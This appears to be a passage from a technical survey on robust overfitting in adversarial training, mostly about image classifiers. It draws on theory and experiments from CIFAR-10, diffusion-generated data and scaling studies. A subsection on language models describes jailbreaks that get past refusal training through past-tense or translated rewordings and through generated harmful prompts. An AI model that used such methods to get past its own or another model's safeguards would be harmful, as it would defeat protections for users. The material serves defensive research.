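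The results without noise are therefore the most relevant to nearly noise-free images. They show that a perfect fit can reduce robustness somewhat even when every label is right, but they come from linear models, and the reduction in the worked example was small. A classifier that fits every training ball in CIFAR-10 and is also robust on new images may well exist, but classifiers that are less robust on new images can minimise the training objective equally well.

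## Can the training process itself explain robust overfitting?

Many classifiers can fit the perturbation ball around every training image, and the training process determines which one the network learns. In adversarial training, the perturbed images depend on the current weights, and training on them changes the weights. Several accounts of robust overfitting start from this feedback.

### A clean rule with memorised exceptions

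Adversarially trained networks usually label clean test images fairly well, even when they do badly on attacked ones. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, constructed a classifier with the same combination of strengths and weaknesses. Let g be an ordinary classifier that is accurate on clean images but easy to attack. Their classifier is

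f(x) = yᵢ if x lies within ε of a training image xᵢ
f(x) = g(x) everywhere else

The classifier labels attacked training images correctly because it assigns the correct label to the whole ball around each training image. Clean test images usually lie outside all the balls, where g labels them, usually correctly. Attacked test images also tend to lie outside the balls, so the attacker only has to make g mislabel them.

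The construction assumes that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so balls with opposite labels never overlap. It also needs most new images to lie far from the training images. Li and Li do not state this second condition, but their theorem fails without it. If only ten different images existed, a training set containing all ten would make f completely robust.

This classifier needs fairly few parameters. To recognise a ball, a network has to compute the distance from x to the ball's centre, which takes about d parameters because the centre has d coordinates. Two more units can switch the memorised label on inside the ball and off outside it. For n training images, this adds about n·d parameters to those of g, ignoring logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million, but a Wide ResNet-28-10 can fit nearly all of the dataset's attacked training images with about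 a quarter as many parameters.

A truly robust classifier can require a far larger network. Li and Li prove that, for some data satisfying their assumptions, any network whose size is less than exponential in d has a robust test error above some fixed constant. Roughly speaking, a robust boundary has to keep its distance from the data everywhere, which may require exponentially many separate bends. A small network cannot produce enough different boundaries to get most of these bends right. It can still memorise the training balls, so adversarial training may lead to memorisation instead. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not show that photographs are this difficult.

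Li and Li confirm experimentally that fitting the balls takes more capacity than fitting the points. They trained a very small convolutional network and larger versions of it on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. When the network was eight times its original size, adversarial training still produced a classifier that gave every image the same label, while standard training produced an accurate one. At 12 times the original size, adversarial training reached 99.3% robust training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, increasing the width factor of a Wide ResNet-34 from 1 to 10 raised its robust training accuracy from 64.2% to 99.6%.

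Large networks can memorise attacked images whose labels are meaningless. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Plain PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES reached nearly 100% training accuracy, even under attack. The network therefore had enough capacity, and the difference came from the training objective. TRADES includes a loss on clean images, and the network fitted only the clean images for the first 25 epochs. PGD training also fitted the random labels when it started with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the loss on attacked images.

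This shows that networks can memorise every ball, but not that they do so when the labels are correct. Li and Li looked for signs of such memorisation by measuring how steeply the loss changes with the pixels. Around training images, the loss was fairly flat inside the training radius and steep outside it, much as the construction predicts. During training on CIFAR-10, the loss became flatter around training images but steeper around test images. These runs lasted only 15 epochs, so they don't cover the late stage at which robust overfitting usually appears.

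Li and Li also prove a bound that connects the steepness around new images to the robust generalisation gap. The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)), where n is the number of training images and d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images this factor is 0.996, compared with 1 for a single image, so the extra images barely tighten the bound.

### Three stages of training

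To show how training could lead to memorisation, Li and Li analyse a two-layer convolutional network on artificial pictures made of patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed pattern multiplied by the label (+1 or −1) and by a strength s. The other patches contain random noise, like the background of a photograph. During training, the attacker can change only s, but can reduce it almost to zero.

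Let U measure how much the network has learned about the signal, and Vᵢ how well it recognises the noise in picture i. With a cubic activation function, the network labels the picture correctly if

clean: s³U + Vᵢ > 0
attacked: (s − ε)³U + Vᵢ > 0

The training loss combines clean and attacked pictures, and training goes through three stages:

1. **The network learns the signal.** Every picture contains the same signal, so they all push the weights towards it. U grows until the network labels clean pictures correctly with some confidence.
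2. **Signal learning stalls.** Clean pictures now have a low loss and push only weakly. Attacked pictures still have a high loss, but they have almost no signal left to learn from.
3. **The network memorises the noise.** It can still lower the loss on an attacked training picture by recognising its noise patches. This is slow, because only one of the n pictures pushes the network to recognise any particular noise.

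For example, suppose s = 10, U = 0.002 and the attack reduces the signal's strength to 1. The signal then contributes 2 on a clean picture but only 0.002 on an attacked one. If memorised noise adds 3 on a training picture, the network still labels it correctly under attack. On a new picture, unfamiliar noise might contribute anything from −0.1 to 0.1. The network labels the clean version correctly, but its label for the attacked version is right only about half the time. Li and Li prove that clean test error and robust training error both approach zero as the dimension grows, while robust test error is at least about 50%.

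All the labels in this model are correct, so memorisation does not require the label noise discussed earlier. But the attack has to remove nearly all of the signal. If it removed only half, the network would still learn from what remained in the attacked pictures. A perturbation of 8/255 seldom removes nearly everything that identifies a photograph. The theorem also gives the errors only at the end of training, so it explains a robust generalisation gap but doesn't show that robust test error was lower earlier in training.

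Li and Li's simulation has a similar limitation. They set both the signal strength and the attack radius to 10, so the attacker could erase the signal completely, and no classifier could have a robust accuracy above 50% on new pictures. After training on 20 pictures, the network had a robust accuracy of 100% on those pictures and 17.5% on new ones. Its clean test accuracy was 98.5%.

Lee and Chung adapted the patch model to a weaker attack and found a different condition for memorisation. If the network can represent the signal in every picture, adversarial training learns it without memorising noise, and robust test error approaches zero. If a few pictures contain a signal that the network cannot represent, their loss stays high and the network fits at least one of them by memorising its noise. An attacker can then add the memorised noise to new pictures, which raises robust test error to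 at least about 50%.

In this version, the attacker may change only the signal patch during training but any patch at test time, so the network never trains against the attack that defeats it. The theory has better support from Lee and Chung's earlier finding that a larger share of unlearnable CIFAR-10 images made robust overfitting worse.

### Do the perturbed images become harder to learn from?

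Tian and Mao (2023), in *On Robust Overfitting*, studied how the perturbed images change during adversarial training. They saved the network at regular intervals and used each saved version to perturb all the training and test images once. For each version, they then gave a new, randomly initialised network standard training on the perturbed training images and tested it on the perturbed test images.

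| Data | Error with the earlier attacker | Error with the later attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6% (epoch 80) | 23.9% (epoch 120) |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.0% (epoch 80) | 49.0% (epoch 120) |
| ImageNet, reduced to ten classes | 21.7% (epoch 20) | 38.5% (epoch 60) |

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Tian, 2025) gives somewhat different figures for CIFAR-10, including both 3.6% and 11.4% for epoch 80, but the error at least doubles whichever figures are used.

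The timing of the rise in the new networks' error matches robust overfitting. On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, their error stayed low. On CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay during adversarial training narrowed the robust generalisation gap and lowered the new networks' error. This connection is surprising because the new networks share no weights with the attacker, and the perturbed images all stay within the usual radius of the originals.

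However, using the saved network to attack both sets of images is a problem. A network saved late in adversarial training resists almost every attack on its training images but fails on many attacked test images. The attacks may therefore change the two sets in different ways, so that the new network learns from one kind of image and is tested on another. If so, the new networks' rising error could be a consequence of robust overfitting rather than a cause. Tian and Mao treat both sets as samples from the same distribution, which would be right only if the saved network did not depend on the training images. A better test would train the new network on attacked versions of images that the saved network was not trained on.

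Tian and Mao explain the growing difficulty by how much the attacks spread out. Suppose that PGD starts from two random points near the same image. The local dispersion γ is the average squared distance between the two points where it ends. If γ is small, two slightly different versions of a picture remain similar after the attack, so learning one should help with the other. Their bound on the new network's generalisation gap is

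gap ≤ (2β/√n) · (√γ + ε√d) + terms that do not depend on the attack

where γ is now averaged over images and β limits how steeply the new network's loss can change with the input.

In their experiments γ did rise during adversarial training, but too little to account for the results. In one set of CIFAR-10 measurements from Tian's thesis, γ stayed between about 0.12 and 0.22, while ε√d was about 1.7, so the sum in brackets increased by less than 10%. Unless β also grew a lot, the bound can't explain why the error at least doubled.

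The directions of the attacks may be more informative than the bound. As training went on, attacked images were closer to the originals, but attacks on the same image pointed in more varied directions. Attacks on a linear classifier all point the same way, so Tian and Mao suspect that the decision boundary becomes more complicated as the network memorises its training images. This is compatible with the earlier finding that adversarial training makes boundaries more linear, because that finding compares adversarial training with standard training rather than the middle of a run with its end. Tian and Mao did not measure the boundary directly, and Tian's thesis describes the cause of the growing spread in attack directions as unclear.

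The thesis also suggests that the sign function in PGD contributes to robust overfitting. A tiny change in the weights can reverse the sign of the gradient at a pixel, which makes the attack move that pixel the other way. In Tian's stability analysis, the bound on the gap goes to zero with more data if the perturbation changes smoothly with the weights, but not if it depends on the gradient's sign. Tian also observed robust overfitting in a network trained and tested with only three PGD steps, so the attack doesn't have to be close to the worst case for it to occur.

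### What the learning rate changes

Robust test error usually falls just after the learning rate drops and then starts to rise, so an explanation based on the training process has to account for both the fall and the rise.

Sabelli's analysis of stochastic gradient descent under ℓ2 attack suggests a reason for the improvement. In linear regression without noise, the true weights fit every clean example perfectly. Standard training stops changing the weights once it reaches these values, because the gradient is zero for every example. Under attack, even the true weights have an error of ε‖θ‖ on each example, so every new example changes them. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust weights. Lowering the rate makes each update smaller, which should let the weights settle closer to the best robust ones.

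The analysis tracks the error exactly in the limit of large input dimension, but it cannot explain robust overfitting. It assumes that training uses a stream of fresh examples, so there is no finite training set to memorise.

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of robust overfitting in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, which describes adversarial training as a game between an attacker and a learner. Lowering the learning rate makes the learner better at fitting individual attacked images, but the attacker's radius stays the same, so the learner gains an advantage and starts to memorise.

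The strongest evidence for this account is their experiment described earlier, in which lowering the learning rate triggered robust overfitting. The weaker overfitting at very large radii also fits, because a larger radius helps the attacker. But robust overfitting can occur without a drop in the learning rate, as it did in the 1,000-epoch runs used to study double descent. Those runs had no weight decay, so the comparison is imperfect, but they suggest that lowering the rate speeds up memorisation rather than making it possible.

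A low learning rate might also let the network settle into a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss considerably. (Li and Li measured a different kind of flatness, which concerns changes to the pixels.) Tian and Mao cite two earlier papers that connect sharp minima with robust overfitting. The most direct evidence comes from Yan and colleagues' optimiser experiments, in which sharpness-aware minimisation prevented robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

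Flatness is less useful for predicting which networks will be robust. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks that had learned true labels with others that had learned random ones. Flatness in weight space could not explain the differences in the robust generalisation gap, and neither could two measures of weight size or the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels. Looking for flat minima may therefore prevent robust overfitting for some reason other than flatness.

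### Features shared between classes

The accounts so far concern what a network learns late in training, but it may also lose useful features. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a network that detects wheels can rule out cats and frogs. The same feature also raises the score for "truck" when the picture shows a car, which adds to the training loss. Wei and colleagues suggest that in adversarial training the network first learns such shared features, then drops them, which reduces the loss further.

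To measure how much the classes rely on the same features, they recorded how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributed to the score for the correct class. They averaged these contributions over the attacked test images from each class, then added up the positive cosine similarities between the averages for every pair of classes. For CIFAR-10, the highest possible total is 90, because each of the ten classes is compared with nine others.

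| Training radius | Score at epoch 10 | Score at the most robust epoch | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |

At a radius of 8/255, the average similarity between two classes fell from about 0.28 to 0.10 as the network overfitted. It did not change significantly at 2/255, where robust overfitting is weak. At very large radii, the network learns fewer shared features, so it has fewer to lose. This could explain why robust overfitting weakens again at those radii, which the stability bounds could not explain.

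Wei and colleagues also show how an attack could discourage shared features in a simple linear model. There are three classes. Each has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares another. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. To recognise a class, the model has to beat both of the other classes. Its own feature helps equally against both, while each shared feature helps against only one, so the weaker of the two shared features limits the margin. The weaker of two such random values averages μ − σ/√π. Since an attack of radius ε costs the model up to 2ε for each unit of weight, training abandons the shared features once

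ε > (μ − σ/√π)/2

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, this happens at a radius of about 0.36, although using the shared features would still increase robust accuracy.

This toy model shows that low robust loss and high robust accuracy can require different features. But it minimises the average loss over all possible data, so it has no training set and cannot produce a gap between training and test error. In real networks, the evidence is mostly correlational. Training with soft labels from a teacher network preserved both the shared features and the robustness, but soft labels could help for other reasons. A more direct test would stop the network from dropping shared features while leaving the labels unchanged.

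### Comparing the accounts

The accounts differ in how directly experiments have tested them.

| Proposed cause | Main evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised training balls | Li and Li found that the loss became flatter around training images and steeper around test images | Correlation |
| Hard images | Lee and Chung added such images and made overfitting worse | Intervention |
| Harder perturbed data | Tian and Mao found that new networks' error rose along with the robust gap | Correlation |
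| Imbalance between attacker and learner | Wang and colleagues changed the timing and size of the learning-rate drop | Intervention |
| Sharp minima | Yan and colleagues changed the optimiser | Intervention, though not on flatness alone |
| Loss of shared features | Wei and colleagues found that classes shared fewer features as robustness fell | Correlation |

Some of these causes could operate together. A lower learning rate could let the network fit individual hard images, which could bend its decision boundary and make later attacks more varied. The lower rate and the hard images would then cause robust overfitting, and the more varied attacks would be a symptom of it.

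Li and Li's patch model predicts memorisation even when every picture contains the same learnable signal, while Lee and Chung's predicts none in that case. The predictions probably differ because Lee and Chung assume a weaker attack, which seems closer to the usual perturbations of photographs.

Researchers also disagree about which training images cause robust overfitting. Dong, Xu and colleagues blame confident labels on images near the decision boundary, where the adversarial loss is high, and largely eliminated robust overfitting by penalising overconfident predictions. Tian and Mao note that Yu, Han and colleagues blame images with a low adversarial loss and propose removing some of them during training. If both remedies work, an image's training loss may not be a good guide to whether fitting it causes harm.

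The two explanations differ most clearly on the effect of more data. If robust overfitting comes from memorising particular images, more images should reduce it. If it comes from dropping shared features to lower the loss, as in the toy model of Wei and colleagues, more data would not help, because the model drops those features even when it trains on the whole distribution. Rice and colleagues got a roughly flat learning curve when they added pseudo-labelled images, which favours memorisation.

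## Does robust learning simply need more data?

In 2018, before anyone had described robust overfitting, Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a robust network on. They also proved that a robust classifier can need far more examples than an accurate one, regardless of the learning algorithm.

### When one example is enough

Their Gaussian model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input has d coordinates and equals its label times a fixed vector θ, plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The length of θ is √d, so the typical size of its coordinates is about 1. σ can be much larger, up to a small multiple of d^(1/4).

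Suppose an input is as large as a CIFAR-10 image, so d = 3,072. Let every entry of θ be 1 or −1, and let σ = 4. A single coordinate predicts the label poorly, because the noise is four times the signal. But a learner with one training example x can multiply it by its label y and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the signals in all the coordinates add up to about 3,072, while the noise partly cancels and typically comes to about 900. The classifier makes a mistake only when the noise outweighs the signal, which happens about 0.04% of the time.

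An ℓ∞ attacker prevents this cancellation. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 10,100 here because the weights are mostly noise. At ε = 0.25, the attack removes about 2,500 of the 3,072. More examples help because the learner can average yx over all of them, which reduces the noise in the weights. For a typical training set, the errors are about:

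| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 0.25 | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 28% | 98% |
| 3 | under 0.001% | 0.3% | 51% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.15% |

With n examples, the noise in each weight is about σ/√n, so the attack gains roughly εdσ/√n from it. To keep this below the signal, d, the learner needs about ε²σ² examples. The model allows σ² to be of order √d, so the number of examples needed for robustness is of order

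ε²√d

For a 3,072-dimensional image, √d is about 55. Ignoring constants, robust learning at ε = 0.5 therefore needs about 14 examples, compared with one for accurate learning.

No other algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that any classifier learned from fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples has a robust error of at least about 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is small in every coordinate, so the attacker can subtract it from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. The training data then no longer helps to tell the two classes apart.

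At d = 3,072, log d is about 8, so the lower bound is about 7ε² examples, again ignoring constants. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that the need for data grows with dimension than as an estimate of how many photographs a network needs.

How much data robust learning needs also depends on the type of data and classifier. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. As in the first model, one example gives low clean error, and linear classifiers need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any attack with ε below 1.

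MNIST digits are almost black and white, and a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of digits a network needed to learn robustly. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on parts of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### When more data makes things worse

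*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2021) studies how the clean test loss of adversarially trained models changes as the training set grows. In its main model, the data are again Gaussian, the loss is −y(w·x), and every weight must lie between −W and W.

For a single coordinate with signal μ, adversarial training sets the weight by comparing the average of yx over the training set with the radius ε. The weight is W if the average is above ε, −W if it is below −ε, and zero if it is in between. If ε is greater than μ, the average settles below ε as examples accumulate, and the model stops using the coordinate. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.2, the expected weight falls from 41% of W after 4 examples to 16% after 100 and 2% after 400. The coordinate was useful on clean inputs, so more data raises the clean loss.

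If the attack is weak, more data always lowers the clean loss. For an attack slightly weaker than the signal, Min and colleagues state a theorem that the loss falls, rises and falls again as the training set grows, which is double descent in sample size. This is hard to reconcile with the rule for the weights, because when ε is below μ, more data makes the average more likely to exceed ε and less likely to be below −ε, so the loss should only fall.

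The simulations are better evidence. With the ordinary error rate in place of the linear loss, attacks 0.7 to 1.0 times the size of the signal made clean error rise temporarily as training examples were added. Standard training can show a similar rise for a different reason, when extra examples bring a model of fixed size closer to the point where it can only just fit them.

These results cover Gaussian data, a two-dimensional toy problem, support vector machines (a type of linear classifier) and linear regression, but no neural networks. Min and colleagues acknowledge that attacks in practice are usually weaker than the signal. They measured clean loss, so their work is relevant to the drop in clean accuracy but not to the robust generalisation gap. Peng and Yang's result that more data can increase robust error is limited to models that fit noisy values exactly.

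Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* that, with few training examples, adversarial training can produce a model with higher robust error than standard training does.

In their linear model, the first coordinate is r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and all the others are irrelevant noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, and by less than r/2, so the right answer never changes. There are fewer examples than irrelevant coordinates, which means that a classifier can separate the training set using noise alone. Training finds the classifier with the largest margin, and the ratio of its weight on the first coordinate to its weight on the noise is

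(r/2 − ε) : γ

where γ is the best margin available from the noise. Standard training corresponds to ε = 0. A larger training radius makes the useful coordinate look weaker, so the classifier relies more on the noise.

For example, with 1,000 coordinates, 50 examples, r = 12 and noise with standard deviation 1, γ is about 4.4. Against an attack of radius 4, standard training gives a robust error of about 0.3%, while adversarial training at that radius gives about 18%. The adversarially trained classifier depends less on the coordinate under attack, but its margin on new inputs is much smaller.

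Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in image classifiers when the attack visibly hid part of the object. On photographs of land birds and water birds, the attacker changed the lighting on the bird. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training on small training sets and a lower one on large sets. Attacks that placed a small black square on CIFAR-10 images gave similar results. The usual ℓ∞ attacks spread small changes over the whole image, so these findings may not apply to them. The findings also give little reason to avoid collecting more data, since the disadvantage of adversarial training disappeared on large training sets.

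### Extra images without labels

In principle, a network could learn much of its robustness from unlabelled images, because robustness mostly means giving the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of each image. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) proved this for the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. In that model, a learner needs only as many labels as it would for clean accuracy, and the additional examples that robustness requires can be unlabelled.

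Pseudo-labels can replace the missing labels. If 80% of them are right, the average of pseudo-label times input is (0.8 − 0.2)θ = 0.6θ plus noise, where θ is the true vector. More inputs reduce the noise but not the 0.6θ, so the average's direction gets closer to that of θ. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) use the same argument in *Robust Alignment* to show that about √d unlabelled points can close the gap.

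For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from a large web collection, added pseudo-labels and trained with TRADES. Their network reached 62.5% robust accuracy and 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for the original TRADES network. With 100,000 extra images, robust accuracy improved about half as much.

The experiment on SVHN separated the value of the images from that of their labels:

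| Training images | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 86.4% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the added images, but they did not make a network robust without adversarial training. A network given standard training on the enlarged CIFAR-10 set reached 96.4% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy.

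### Millions of generated images

Researchers no longer need to collect extra images, because diffusion models can generate them. These models learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into new ones. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated up to 50 million images in the style of CIFAR-10 and trained Wide ResNet-28-10 networks on mixtures of real and generated images. Every network trained for 400 epochs of 50,000 images each. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

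| Generated images | At the best epoch | At the last epoch | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% | 91 |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% | 171 |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% | 274 |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% | 365 |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% | 395 |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% | 394 |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% | 395 |

Robust overfitting shrank steadily as generated images were added, and was gone by 500,000 images. This is the clearest evidence that robust overfitting comes from a shortage of training examples. Rice and colleagues added about as many pseudo-labelled images in 2020 and still saw large fluctuations late in training. The later networks used a running average of the weights, which probably smoothed out such fluctuations. The network trained without generated images also used averaging and still lost nine points, so averaging alone did not prevent robust overfitting.

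As the number of generated images increased, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose, so the robust generalisation gap narrowed. With few images, the network trains on each one hundreds of times and can memorise it. In 400 epochs it draws about 14 million generated images, so with a pool of 50 million it rarely trains on the same one twice. This also helps explain why the last rows of the table differ so little.

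With 20 million generated images, longer training helped instead of hurting, as extending it from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. A larger network trained with 50 million images reached 70.7% robust accuracy and 93.3% clean accuracy. These experiments date from 2023, but *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still describes this approach as arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting.

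The success of generated images complicates the scarce-data explanation. The diffusion model for CIFAR-10 learned only from that dataset's 50,000 training images, so its output contains no information about cats and trucks beyond what those images and the model's design supply. The lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved applies to every learning algorithm, including one that trains a generator and then trains a classifier on its output. If 50,000 images were too few by that bound, the generator could not have helped.

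So CIFAR-10 already contained enough information for a robust accuracy of at least 70%, but plain adversarial training did not extract it. Wang, Pang and colleagues' best network outperformed the best earlier network trained with extra real images, which had reached 66.6%. In practice, adversarial training needs more examples, but they don't have to be new real-world data.

The quality of the generated images matters too. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained on one million poor images, made by stopping the diffusion model after five steps, and got a robust accuracy of 57.8%. With 20 steps, they got 63.4%.

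Huang and colleagues used a diffusion model without generating any images from it. They trained the classifier so that its internal representation of an attacked image could predict the diffusion model's representation of the original image with a little noise added. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.3% to 57.7%, and clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2%.

The benefit seems to come from learning to generate images. Replacing the diffusion model with a network trained to classify noisy images reduced robust accuracy to slightly below that of the ordinary recipe.

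Other changes to the training method can narrow the gap without more data. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) compared an older method with a new one on CIFAR-100, each using 50,000 generated images. The new method reduced the robust generalisation gap from 14.3 points to 2.5 and raised robust accuracy from 31.0% to 36.2%.

### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further larger networks and more generated images could take CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images, mostly showing each image only once, and fitted the test loss with the formula

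loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were infinite. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on the quality of the generated images.

According to the formula, network size (N) and the amount of training data (D) should increase at about the same rate when the generated images are good. By this standard, earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters on more data, using as much computation as the previous best network, which had 267 million parameters. The smaller network's robust accuracy was 71.6%, about one percentage point higher than the larger network's. Their best network, trained on 500 million samples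 including repeats, reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy.

The fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Training their own best network took a little over 10^21 operations. The curves are therefore extrapolated by nearly nine orders of magnitude, and the plateau could easily be some way above or below 90%.

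To find a reason for the plateau, they examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label them. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on these images and about 25 points more on the originals. If people also correctly labelled every attacked image that the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5%.

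Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, because too few of the four labellers could recognise the original class with any confidence. Some of these images no longer showed a clear object, and others seemed to show an object of the wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

This study was small, the people who did it knew its purpose, and the close match between 90.5% and the predicted plateau may be partly luck. But it shows that a radius of 8/255 is large enough to change what some small photographs appear to depict. This gives only limited support to Dong and colleagues' argument that adversarial training creates label noise, because the attacks targeted a very robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that such attacks fool people more easily.

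Improvements published in 2025 and 2026 have been smaller. Huang and colleagues list a 2025 vision transformer, trained with 50 million generated images, that reached 71.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding their own method raised robust accuracy to 72.0% and clean accuracy to 95.1%. Both networks are less robust than the best one from 2024, which trained on a different set of 300 million generated images. On ImageNet, at the smaller radius of 4/255, their best network reached 56.4% robust accuracy using four million generated images.

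More data does much less for robustness without adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models, almost all with standard training, against visible changes such as geometric patterns and altered styles. The attacks' success rate was about 3 points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. These attacks had no size limit, so the figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

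### Language models and missing prompts

Developers also use adversarial training to make language models refuse harmful requests. An attacker can rephrase such a request or add text to it until the model complies. In a common form of this training, the inner step perturbs the numerical vectors that represent the words of a prompt, making a harmful answer more likely. The outer step then trains the model to refuse anyway.

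Adversarially trained language models still fail on simple rewordings. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that a model may refuse a request that contains a carefully optimised attack, but comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a less common language. They argue that the training sets contain too few of the ways people might ask for something harmful. Perturbing the prompts in the set doesn't fill this gap, because a translation is too far from the original prompt.

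To get more varied prompts, they used a diffusion language model, which can start from a given answer and generate prompts that might have led to it. For each harmful request in their training set, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that were best at drawing out a harmful answer. They then applied an existing adversarial training method to the resulting 1,600 prompts.

Hu and colleagues give three main pieces of evidence:

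- Prompts from the diffusion model worked on other language models much more often than attacks optimised against a single model did. This suggests that they exploit weaknesses that many models share.
- The generated prompts were also much more varied than those from two standard attacks.
- Models trained on them were considerably more robust to a range of attacks than models from earlier methods. Hu and colleagues used the same number of weight updates throughout and tuned the settings on the existing method, so the new prompts are the most likely cause.

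The last result may be somewhat inflated, because one of the test attacks generates its prompts in the same way as the new training set. Hu and colleagues prove that if the generated prompts closely follow the distribution of real ones, low loss on the generated prompts guarantees low loss on real ones. But their method keeps only the 16 most effective prompts out of 1,000, which changes the distribution, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it.

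The image and language problems both look like a shortage of data, but the missing data differs. CIFAR-10's training and test images come from the same source, and adversarially trained networks label most of the clean test images correctly but fail when an attacker perturbs those images within the radius used in training. A language model can fail on an ordinary sentence that no attacker has optimised, because its training set contained nothing similar. Hu and colleagues did not measure how robustness on new prompts changes during training, so their results don't show whether robust overfitting also occurs in language models.

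Generated data also plays a different role in each case. The image generator learned from the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so it helped the classifier make better use of them. The diffusion language model had already learned from a large body of other text, so it could supply phrasings that the original prompts lacked.

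## What would remain with unlimited data?

Unlimited data would remove robust overfitting and close the robust generalisation gap, but some robust error could remain, as could some of the loss of clean accuracy. All of that loss remains in some theoretical models and disappears in others. It is not obvious which of these models better describe photographs.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

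Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class problem in which robustness always costs accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean of ηy. (Yu and colleagues used a small version of this problem in one of their logistic regression experiments.)

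Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 is right 99.87% of the time, because most of the noise cancels. Suppose an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every feature by 0.06. The shift barely affects the first feature, which is always +1 or −1. But it is twice the mean of each weak feature, so the attacker can give the weak features of one class the same distribution as those of the other.

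The table also includes a weighted sum of all the features, with weights that suit a weaker attack of radius 0.015.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.015 | Accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 93% | 0.1% |
| First feature alone | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Weighted sum of all features | 99.9% | 98% | 2% |

No classifier can do well in both the first and last columns. If an attacked input's first feature is right, its weak features point to the wrong class, so it looks just like a clean input from that class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier has to treat the two alike, and the attacked inputs are 19 times as common (95% against 5%). Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error of δ can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. The limit is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%.

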